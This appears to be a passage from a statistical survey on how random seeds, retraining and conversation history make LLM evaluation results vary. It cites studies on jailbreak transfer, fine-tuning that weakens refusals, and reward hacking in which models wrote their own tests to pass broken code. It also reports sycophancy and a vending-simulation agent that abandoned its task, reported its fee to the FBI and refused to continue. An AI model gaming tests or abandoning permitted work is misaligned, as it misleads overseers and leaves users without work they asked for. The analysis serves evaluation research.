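But all five runs looked up the results of interactions in the same table, which a small network trained to imitate the language model had computed in advance. Guan and colleagues trained five kinds of imitator and compared how often each made agents change their minds. On a claim about unemployment, the imitators' rates differed from the language model's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points, far more than the seeds differed from one another. The five runs therefore amount to a single observation for anyone who wants to know what would happen with another imitator or another language model.

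### Why one score per run is not enough

An experiment with one score per run measures the sum $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n$ but cannot separate its two parts. In the flight-delay study, the agent stops after one program, so the scores cannot show whether a high result came from luck that would even out over a hundred similar tasks or from a habit that the agent would keep. The check on SWE-bench was possible only because each benchmark run contains 500 results and repeated tries at each task show how much noise to expect.

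A second measurement of the same run can separate the two. Suppose that each run gives a score $A$ from one stretch of work and a score $B$ from another. If both equal the run's own long-run average plus independent noise, then across runs

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)=\sigma_b^2.$$

Runs that do well in the first stretch will then tend to do well in the second. Slow mixing has the same effect when the stretches are close together, so they should be far apart. Simulations such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending-machine business, run long enough to allow this, but a single coding task usually ends too soon.

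Repeating only the scoring shows how much results vary because of the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across three complete runs. When a language model judged one fixed set of records three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points, so much of the apparent variation between runs may come from the judge. Three repeats are too few to be sure. For a second model, Kimi 2.6, the standard deviation was 0.79 points when only the judging was repeated and 0.70 points across complete runs, even though complete runs also include the judge's noise.

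Checks within one run are not necessarily independent measurements. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks and checked many parts of each result. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client in the accounting software as a person instead of a company. It failed that check, worth 1 point out of 33, and four later checks, worth 9 points in total, because they looked for invoices and payments under the company's name. An evaluator who counted the five failures as independent would overestimate how much evidence the run provides about the agent's reliability.

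Shi and colleagues treat checks as independent when they explain why agents so rarely complete a whole task. They calculate that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 checks passes all of them only 54% of the time. If failures cluster in the same runs, this calculation is too pessimistic, because more runs have no failures at the same average pass rate.

The traffic simulation in *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) comes closer to the needed design. A language model drives each car and makes many decisions per run. The variation from one decision to the next was 1.0 to 4.8 times as large as the variation between cars, and at least 1.9 times as large in most runs. The researchers also averaged each car's decisions over a whole run to see whether it tended to speed up or brake. The direction of this tendency was not stable from one run to the next, which counts against a lasting driving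 style. A car might still have a style that lasts for only one run, but noise left over in the average would look the same. Comparing the first and second halves of each car's decisions within a run would help distinguish the two.

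## Experiments that repeat the training of a model

Researchers have to train a model again to find out how much its weights depend on chance, because repeating an agent run does not change the weights.

The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. When training ends, the weights stop changing, so a released model and all its sessions count as one training run.

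The variance formula for $K$ runs of $n$ steps, $\sigma_b^2/K+\sigma_w^2/(Kn)$, also applies when $K$ is the number of trained models and $n$ is the number of sessions with each. With one released model, the first term stays at $\sigma_b^2$ no matter how many people use it.

Suppose a company trains three models by the same recipe with different seeds and tests each in 100,000 sessions. They fail in 4%, 6% and 11% of sessions, and each figure is accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. The mean is 7%. Treating the 300,000 sessions as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 points, but the spread between the three models gives 2.1 points, about 45 times as large. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the recipe's average failure rate runs from zero to about 16%. Another million sessions with the same models would not noticeably narrow this interval, but a fourth model with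 a typical result would reduce the margin of error from 9 points to about 6.

Recording the seed is not enough to reproduce a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. The copies differed from the original, and from each other, almost as much as models trained from different seeds did. The two copies ran on the same hardware and software, so only tiny irregularities in how graphics processors calculate can have made them differ from each other.

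### Early studies of training seeds

Early warnings came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the seed. They averaged the results in two groups of five, and the averages looked as if they came from two different algorithms. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits are bound to show a striking difference. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

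Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Each trained agent's score was its average over 100 rounds of play, so more rounds would have removed little of the remaining variation. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five training runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, and that the published scores probably put one pair of algorithms in the wrong order. Few laboratories can afford that many runs. They advised publishing intervals instead of single figures, and averaging the middle half of the scores, because that average varies less than the median.

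Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task. Only the last layer, 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, started from random values. They combined each of 25 sets of initial values with each of 25 data orders on three small datasets, and 15 with 15 on a larger one. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points on a task with 2,500 training examples and 0.28 points on the one with 67,000. Holding either the initial values or the data order constant hardly reduced the spread.

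On the small datasets, some runs failed and scored about the same as always giving the most common answer. The scores then formed two clusters, with few models near the mean. The best of the 625 runs on the 2,500-example task scored 77.3%, while an earlier publication reported 70.4% with the same model. A team that tries many seeds and publishes the best result can therefore appear to have a better method.

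### Repeated pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, costs far more to repeat. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty models, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two models of the largest size, whose training error suddenly jumped and whose performance fell.

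Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Models that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5. Two models can thus have the same failure rate but fail on different questions, which a user who asks mostly one kind of question may notice.

The effect of the seed also depends on what is measured. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five 300-million-parameter models had average losses with a standard deviation of only 0.008. Across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), loss and results on one benchmark were fairly stable, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly, even when all the models read the data in the same order. Stable loss across seeds is therefore poor evidence that other behaviour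 is stable.

These models are all far smaller than today's leading ones. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of larger models, ten with 7 billion parameters each, but its developers never released the intermediate versions.

### Refusals, harmful answers and reward hacking

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tested whether a *jailbreak*, a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals, works equally well on a retrained model. They took base models from 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each, then gave every base model the same safety training under two further seeds, which made 150 models. Every model answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues then correlated the prompts' success rates between each pair of models.

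| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, followed by separate safety training | 0.984 |
| The data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and this noise would lower the correlation even between identical models. Chang and colleagues estimated the noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, and corrected for it. The remaining drop in correlation reflects differences between the models. Most of it comes from repeating the pretraining, and switching to different data lowers the correlation only slightly further.

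The recipe mattered more for how often jailbreaks succeeded overall. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though the intervals around these shares are wide. Within a single recipe, only the last two sources remain, and together they account for 51 points. A team that repeats just the safety training, which is much cheaper, would see 19 of those points, or a little over a third of the variance due to chance.

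Fine-tuning is known to have a side effect: it can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary datasets with five seeds each, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Harmful answers became more common in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, one seed led to a model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another to one that fulfilled 82%. Random word choice during the test contributed to this gap, but by itself it would typically produce a gap of less than 5 percentage points between the highest and lowest of five equally safe models.

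Reinforcement learning can also teach a model *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one set-up, a model could write its own test and so pass with code that did not work. They recorded the training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight recipes. The median step for five runs differed from the median for the other five by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for the worst recipe.

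The mechanism resembles Pólya's urn. The model rarely finds the loophole at first, but each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, so an early chance discovery can make hacking dominant sooner. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of this process and fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model. Its median error was 11.3%, lower than the error from using five real runs of the target recipe, probably because it could generate 100 simulated runs per recipe with very little compute.

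Every repeat may end in hacking if training goes on long enough, in which case the runs differ only in when hacking takes over. But a developer stops training at some step. If hacking has taken over in only some of the runs by then, whether the released model mostly hacks depends on the seed, and the difference lasts as long as the model is in use.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes, with three seeds each, by how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its written reasoning. Under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, the three results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant when tested within its own run, so any one of them could have looked convincing alone, yet one had the opposite sign from the other two. More test questions would have made each result more certain without resolving the disagreement between runs.

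### Who needs other seeds

A hospital that has chosen one released model needs to know how that model behaves, so testing it more thoroughly is a better use of money than testing models trained from other seeds. Chang and colleagues' results support this, because they suggest that a model from another seed is a poor substitute. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one against one model was also the most effective against the other in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a base model but had separate safety training. Old test results therefore keep some value when a provider updates only the later stages of training, but much less after a new pretraining run.

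A researcher who says that method A is better than method B is making a claim about models that nobody has trained yet. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe overlooking this. They had fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building five more sets of training data because accuracy was not improving. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. The error bar usually quoted for such a test, ±3.4 points, covers only the variation due to the choice of questions.

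They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These counts are rough because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. However, all three models reasoned in Greek despite their different seeds.

Many researchers lack the budget for even three training runs, and some argue that one can be enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed if the spread within the trial shows that the spread between seeds must be small. Its example is a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check, in a trial where the result varied little between prompts. This reasoning confuses variation between prompts with variation between training runs. Consistent results across prompts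 show that this model was measured precisely, but repeating the training could produce a model with different, equally consistent results. The guide more soundly rejects single-seed claims about a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning or about stability between runs.

Training a model only once is easier to justify when the effect is very large. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained each version of an AI tutor once and found that its tutoring collapsed in 100% of cases. It argues that a total collapse is unlikely to be bad luck, and adds that the collapse recurred on 200 new cases. Those cases tested the same models, so they don't show what would happen with other seeds. The collapse of every version is more persuasive, because each version was a separate training run with its own random start. If only half of all such runs collapsed, five in a row would do so about 3% of the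 time.

Some repeated experiments find that the seed matters little. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the scores of a 32-billion-parameter coding model had a standard deviation below 0.5 points across three seeds, and three training settings ranked in the same order under every seed. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares two ways of training a 35-billion-parameter agent, with three models trained by each method. All three models from one method beat all three from the other, by an average of 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones. If the methods were equally good, all three models from that method would come out ahead in only one experiment in 20. But all six models started from the same partly trained model, so the comparison only captures random variation from the last stage of training.

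A substitute that takes less compute is to question one trained model several times. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, collected five answers to each of 50 prompts and acknowledges that this does not replace training with several seeds. Repeated questioning estimates the variance within one training run, which is seldom the variance in doubt.

Developers often forecast how a larger model will perform by training one model at each smaller size and extending the trend. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested how much results can vary between models of the same size. To avoid repeating whole pretraining runs, they reset the last layers of an existing model to random values 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. At half a billion parameters, the results formed two clusters.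 Some copies never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. At 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 copies learned the format.

If a developer trains only one model at each size, the larger model's ability can look like a sudden gain or like steady progress, depending on whether the smaller model's run happened to succeed. In similar experiments on addition, with hundreds of seeds, the most common result jumped at a certain size while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Training several small models at each size would let the developer estimate that share, and so the chance that the next model has the ability. The spread between seeds gives only the minimum uncertainty of that forecast, because the next model will usually differ in its data and methods as well.

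## Conversations and long-running agents followed step by step

Every conversation with a released model uses the same weights, but the text in its context differs. A chance difference early in that text may affect everything that follows, or stop mattering after a few turns. Studies that follow individual runs for many steps can help show which happens.

### Conversations that take a wrong turn

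In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model a task in one message with giving it the same task in pieces over several messages. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks this way. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers follow one message at a time. A second language model played the user.

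Fifteen models took part in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with ten for each combination of model, instruction and format. Scores were 39% lower on average when the task arrived one piece at a time. Splitting the task did little harm by itself, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction.

Laban and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same instruction. They called the 90th percentile of the scores *aptitude* and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles *unreliability*. In the gradual conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. A good attempt and a bad attempt at the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

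These two measures depend partly on the average. Most of the tasks are pass-or-fail, so results must vary widely on an instruction that a model solves about half the time. Ten attempts include at least two passes and two failures about 26% of the time if each attempt has a 90% chance of passing, and about 91% of the time if each has a 65% chance. A lower average can therefore increase unreliability without any separate cause. But the increase does show that the extra failures are not confined to instructions the model can no longer solve, and that the result on many instructions now depends on how the particular conversation goes.

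Conversations also amplify small differences. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it received the whole instruction at once, but about 30 points when the task arrived in pieces, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Repeated coding runs at temperature 0 also diverge after one token differs, and in a conversation the user then responds to a different reply.

To test whether the drop in performance lasts, Laban and colleagues ended the gradual conversation on the four pass-or-fail tasks with a message that repeated every piece of the instruction. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list in a new conversation. Because a simulation stops at the first correct answer, the repetition could help only the 40.9% of conversations that had failed until then, and about 43% of those succeeded. The failed conversations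 may have involved harder instructions, but even if they accounted for every failure in the new-conversation test, a new conversation would have solved at least 78% of them. The earlier messages therefore lowered the model's performance even after it had all the information it needed.

Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that an early guess is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, and that the failures come from a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. For example, the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, and the model may treat the next piece of the request as approval.

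Liu and colleagues' remedy is a *mediator*, another language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which is all the assistant answers. They also put the pieces of each instruction into a natural order, because a random order might confuse a model for other reasons. GPT-5.2's average still fell from above 90% to 48.5% without the mediator, but recovered to 72.6% with it. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, tools that only summarised the conversation or stored facts from it helped much less, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

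From these results, Liu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn generation is "not inherently prone to high variance", but their evidence is weak. They measured reliability as 100 minus the average difference between the best and worst of five attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 88.7 with complete instructions, 56.2 in gradual conversations and 69.9 with the mediator, which restored about 42% of the loss. None of the three models tested regained more than about half. The mediator also replaces the conversation with a single request, so the improvement confirms that models are more consistent with single requests, but not that they are consistent in conversations.

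The two explanations give different reasons for the first wrong assumption, but in both it often persists until the end of the conversation. A user who corrected it might prevent that, so the size of the effect in these simulations depends partly on how passive the simulated user is.

### How much one turn affects the next

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each answer in a conversation showed a given behaviour, instead of giving the whole conversation one score. They asked a model 20 questions in a row, ordered so that neighbouring questions had similar subjects. The behaviours were hallucination (here, any wrong answer), refusal, and sycophancy, which means going along with the user against the facts. They generated 100 conversations for each of three open models and six datasets.

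They then fitted the two-state chain that describes an assistant that breaks and recovers. If the behaviour starts with probability $a$ and stops with probability $b$, the probabilities of staying in each state add up to the *trace*:

$$\text{trace}=(1-a)+(1-b)=1+\lambda.$$

A trace of 1 means no carry-over, because the behaviour is then equally likely whether or not it occurred in the previous turn. A trace of 2 means that neither state ever ends. Substituting $\lambda=\text{trace}-1$ into the formula for the effective sample size of a long chain gives

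$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{2-\text{trace}}{\text{trace}}.$$

| Behaviour | Trace, similar questions | Effective size of 1,000 turns | Trace, shuffled questions | Trace, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 770 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 790 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 270 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 260 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
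| Rejecting a right answer that the user doubts | 1.33 | 500 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Accepting a wrong answer that the user insists on | 1.14 | 750 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The effective sizes are for the conversations with similar questions. Even for refusal, which has the strongest carry-over, λ is near 0.6, so the influence of any one turn falls below 1% after about nine more turns. Simhi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only for hallucination and sycophancy, and found traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

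However, the trace measures only the correlation between neighbouring turns, and a fixed quantity can also produce that correlation. In pooled tosses of the two coins, heads follows heads with probability 5/6 and tails follows tails with probability 1/2, so the trace is 1.33, the same as for models that reject a right answer because the user doubts it. If the correlation comes from carry-over that fades as it does in the chain, 1,000 turns give as much information as about 500 independent ones, but only as much as three if it comes from something fixed for the whole conversation.

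The shuffled questions help to decide between these possibilities. Something fixed for the whole conversation would link neighbouring answers whatever the order of the questions, but shuffling reduced the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues also found that the previous turn had a much stronger influence than the turns two or three steps back. In Pólya's urn, where every past draw counts equally, the influence would decline only gradually. Both results suggest that most of the carry-over is short-lived. The remaining correlation of 0.06 leaves some doubt, because if it came from a fixed quantity, even an endless conversation would give only about as much information as 17 independent turns.

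It is less clear that earlier answers cause later ones. When neighbouring questions resemble each other, a model with no memory might refuse several dangerous requests in a row and then answer several harmless ones. To separate the two effects, Simhi and colleagues compared answers to the same question after different previous answers, using one model, Llama 3.1. The results, shown in the last column of the table, range from 1.03 to 1.20. History does have an effect, but similar questions probably account for much of the original trace. The tests also excluded questions that always received the same kind of answer, which made up between 67% and 91% of all the repeated questions in the similar-question conversations, so history matters less for a typical question.

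Simhi and colleagues propose that a "geometric trap" in the model's internal representations keeps it in one behaviour. They averaged the model's internal activity over answers with and without the behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination, and larger angles went with larger traces across models and datasets. But when they shuffled the questions, most of the carry-over disappeared while the angles hardly changed. A wide angle alone therefore cannot keep a model in a behaviour, and the conversation must also contribute.

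### Accuracy that drifts under repeated questioning

An average over the first few turns can also differ from the long-run average because all conversations begin the same way. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a multiple-choice question and then sent the same short follow-up nine times. The follow-ups, such as "Think again" or "Are you sure?", contained no new information.

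They treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two states of a chain and calculated the accuracy it would eventually reach. On mathematics questions with the follow-up "Are you sure?", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy began at 41.4%, and the chain's long-run accuracy was 25.8%. Repeating the question without a follow-up changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so the pressure to reconsider probably caused most of the decline. On a much harder test, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose slightly from about 10%. A model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers to lose, so even random changes can raise its accuracy.

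The chain predicted accuracy at turn 10 well, with errors of 0.4 and 3.8 points for two models that had received "Think again". This does not establish that all conversations approach the same long-run accuracy, because He and colleagues used the same switching probabilities for every question and compared the chain with averages over all questions. Average accuracy could settle at 50% if a model kept switching on every question, or if it ended up permanently right on half the questions and permanently wrong on the rest. To tell these cases apart, one could count how often an answer that is correct at turn 5 is still correct at turn 10, and compare the count with the chain's prediction.

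### Agents that run a business

Most of these conversations are short. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) follows agents for much longer as they run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sends an assistant to restock the machine. It can read its most recent 30,000 tokens and keep notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

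The models are now old, but the study shows how differently long runs can turn out. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth of any model, $2,217.93, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Only three of its five runs made a gain, so the other two must have ended between $476 and $500, and the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,370. The overall average falls between the two groups, much as 3/4 falls between the long-run averages of the two coins.

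Many failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent instead declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and then refused to continue. In the worst run of another model, o3-mini, the agent began describing its actions instead of using its tools, and it did not use a tool again for about 1,300 messages.

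Backlund and Petersson write that derailed agents rarely recovered. One that did, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, announced early on that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date of an email, worked out that the goods had arrived, and made some sales. Unlike bankruptcy, which ends the run under the rules, derailment is therefore not strictly an absorbing state, although a run of 2,000 messages may be too short for most agents to escape it.

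The recent history of a derailed agent fills with messages about failure. The agent rereads them before each new action, which may keep it derailed. Erasing the agent's recent messages and notes would test this explanation. GPT-4o mini did worse with longer memories than with a 10,000-token memory, which is indirect evidence for the explanation, though each setting had only five runs. Running out of memory does not seem to trigger the failures, since across nine models the day the memory filled up had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day sales stopped.

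For the human comparison, one person did a single five-hour run and finished with $844.05. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary less than the models, and the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely, but one run gives no information about spread, and even five give little. Given the two groups of results, the 95% interval around Sonnet's average extends at least $2,000 in either direction, so its higher average does not establish that Sonnet typically beats this person.

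The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The research group Epoch AI describes the headline score as the average final bank balance over five runs, but gives no measure of the spread between them. A model that earns $5,000 every time would get the same score as one that earns $25,000 once and nothing in the other four runs, although a business owner would have good reason to prefer the first. The benchmark's human reference of about $63,000 a year also lacks a spread, because it is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn. Higher averages on the new benchmark are therefore not evidence that runs have become more alike. Publishing the five individual balances would be more informative and require no extra runs.

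### Conversations between two models

When two models talk to each other, no user brings in new questions or corrections. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. In *self-play*, both speakers were copies of the same model. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

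The self-play debates began in a common region of this space, and then each model's debates moved towards a different region. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs returned to comparable regions. Removing the roles of supporter and opponent did not change the general pattern. On this measure, chance events early in a debate seem to matter less than which model is speaking.

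One of their statistics is less convincing than it looks. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of its own final replies, and took any value above 1 as a sign of separation. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the average squared distances of two models' replies from their own centres, and $d$ is the distance between the centres, this score equals

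$$\frac{W_A+W_B+d^2}{W_A}=1+\frac{W_B+d^2}{W_A}.$$

The score can never be less than 1. Two groups of replies with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight reported models scored less than that. The plots of debates moving apart, and of repeated runs ending close together, are better evidence, but the regions are broad and there were only three seeds. Two runs could end in the same region and still differ in how often they contain a false statement.

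A model's behaviour also depends on its partner. In debates between different models, the two speakers' final replies were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (reaching the partner's usual region). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models that debated with Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. In a service where agents work in pairs, each agent keeps the same partner throughout a conversation, so a log of one pairing may not show how either model behaves with others.

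How long the effect of an assigned role lasted depended on the model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions, whichever side they had to argue, while Grok kept an extreme position throughout.

Older and simpler models can get stuck in repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B that had not been trained to follow instructions, and let them continue each other's text for 25 turns. Of the 50 conversations, 35 fell into a loop that lasted until the final turn. In one of them, the models produced sentence after sentence about liking to go to the local grocery store, pharmacy and post office.

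Whether such runs agree depends on what is measured. If every conversation eventually became repetitive and stayed that way, all would have the same long-run share of repetitive turns. But each might repeat a different phrase, and then the frequency of the word "pharmacy" would differ between runs however long they continued. Maiti and colleagues used each opening sentence only once, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the opening from chance.

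### Why reachable does not mean quickly reached

In the clearest case of forgetting, the word game in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, the starting word soon stopped mattering. The agent receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and has to produce another. BUZZY is one such word. In one test, the agent took ten steps from each of 100 starting words, including strings with no meaning. The word ATTITUDE came up in 89 of the 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, typically within two steps, and in 99 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, typically after one.

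GPT-5 nano explored far more widely. The only evidence that its starting point stops mattering is the map of its moves, where 630 of the 645 words can all be reached from one another. The paper does not measure a mixing time for this agent.

The time can vary widely between agents that pass the same reachability test. Suppose the 630 words form a circle, and at each step an agent stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring words. It can get from any word to any other, but the influence of its starting word takes about 40,000 steps to shrink to roughly a third. If an agent instead picks any of the 630 words at random at each step, its starting word has no influence after one step.

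GPT-5 nano is probably much closer to the fast case. The experiment recorded 9,473 different moves, or about 15 possible next words for each word, so the map looks nothing like a circle. But even with this many moves, a run could stay in one group of words for a very long time if the words formed two densely connected groups with only a rare passage between them.

A short mixing time in the word game would not imply a short one in an ordinary chat. The game keeps only the current word at each step, whereas a chat keeps its earlier messages in the context, and Zekri and colleagues show that a larger context window slows mixing. Permanent notes may slow it further, because old text can remain available after it leaves the window.

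### Which differences last

Whether an early event persists seems to depend on whether later steps have to build on it. A wrong assumption about a program affects every later version, and a shop that runs out of stock has nothing to sell the next day. In the task conversations and the vending simulation, such errors often lasted until the end of the run. Loops between models also persisted, because each model continued the repetitive text it had just received.

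The effect of a single refusal or false answer mostly faded when the next question was about something else. The starting word in the word game and the random seed in the self-play debates also had little effect on the measures used. In all three cases, either new input arrived or the model's own tendencies made different runs converge.

This pattern is an inference from separate studies, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of event in the same agent. It is also limited to the lengths researchers observed, at most 25 turns in these conversations and 2,000 messages in the vending simulation. Within those limits, 20 unrelated questions in one chat give nearly as much information about how often a model refuses as 20 independent observations would, while 20 steps of a project that went wrong at the second step may give little more than a single observation.

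## Deployment logs and incidents in live services

The longest runs in the previous section lasted 2,000 messages, and the researchers could start each one from the same point. A live service handles far more messages, from many users at once, and nobody can rerun a month of its traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two periods when its service got worse. In both, the quality of an answer could depend on a factor that was hidden from the user and stayed the same for much of a conversation.

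### Sticky routing in August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing system began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, ones meant for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18. About 30% of people who used the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

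The routing was also "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same one, so the server was nearly constant within a conversation.

Stickiness is one reason why the 16% does not describe any particular user. Suppose that each user sent 20 requests in the worst hour. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, about 97% of users would have had at least one misrouted request, and the average would have been about three. If all 20 requests instead went to the server chosen for the first, 84% of users would have had no misrouted requests and 16% would have had all 20 misrouted. The share of misrouted requests is 16% in both cases, but ρ, the correlation between two steps of the same run, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the real routing was somewhere in between.

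The 30% does not describe one user's experience either, because it counts a person with one misrouted message the same as a person with hundreds. It also depends on how much people used the service. At a constant rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 independently routed requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. With perfectly sticky routing, a user would have had the same chance after 45 separate conversations, however many messages each contained.

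How large the incident appears depends on the average chosen. Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) reported on September 9 that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That is compatible with the later figures. If the share of affected requests stayed at 0.8% until August 29 and traffic was steady, the average from August 5 to September 4 was below 4%, even if every hour after August 29 was as bad as the worst one.

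No one could have calculated either figure from one user's log. The 16% is an average over many users in one hour, and a user with sticky routing might have had a rate of 0% or 100% in that hour. The 30% is a share of users, so one user contributes only a yes or no, however many messages they send. Users also could not tell from the replies alone which server had answered. The rates were much lower for customers who bought access through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

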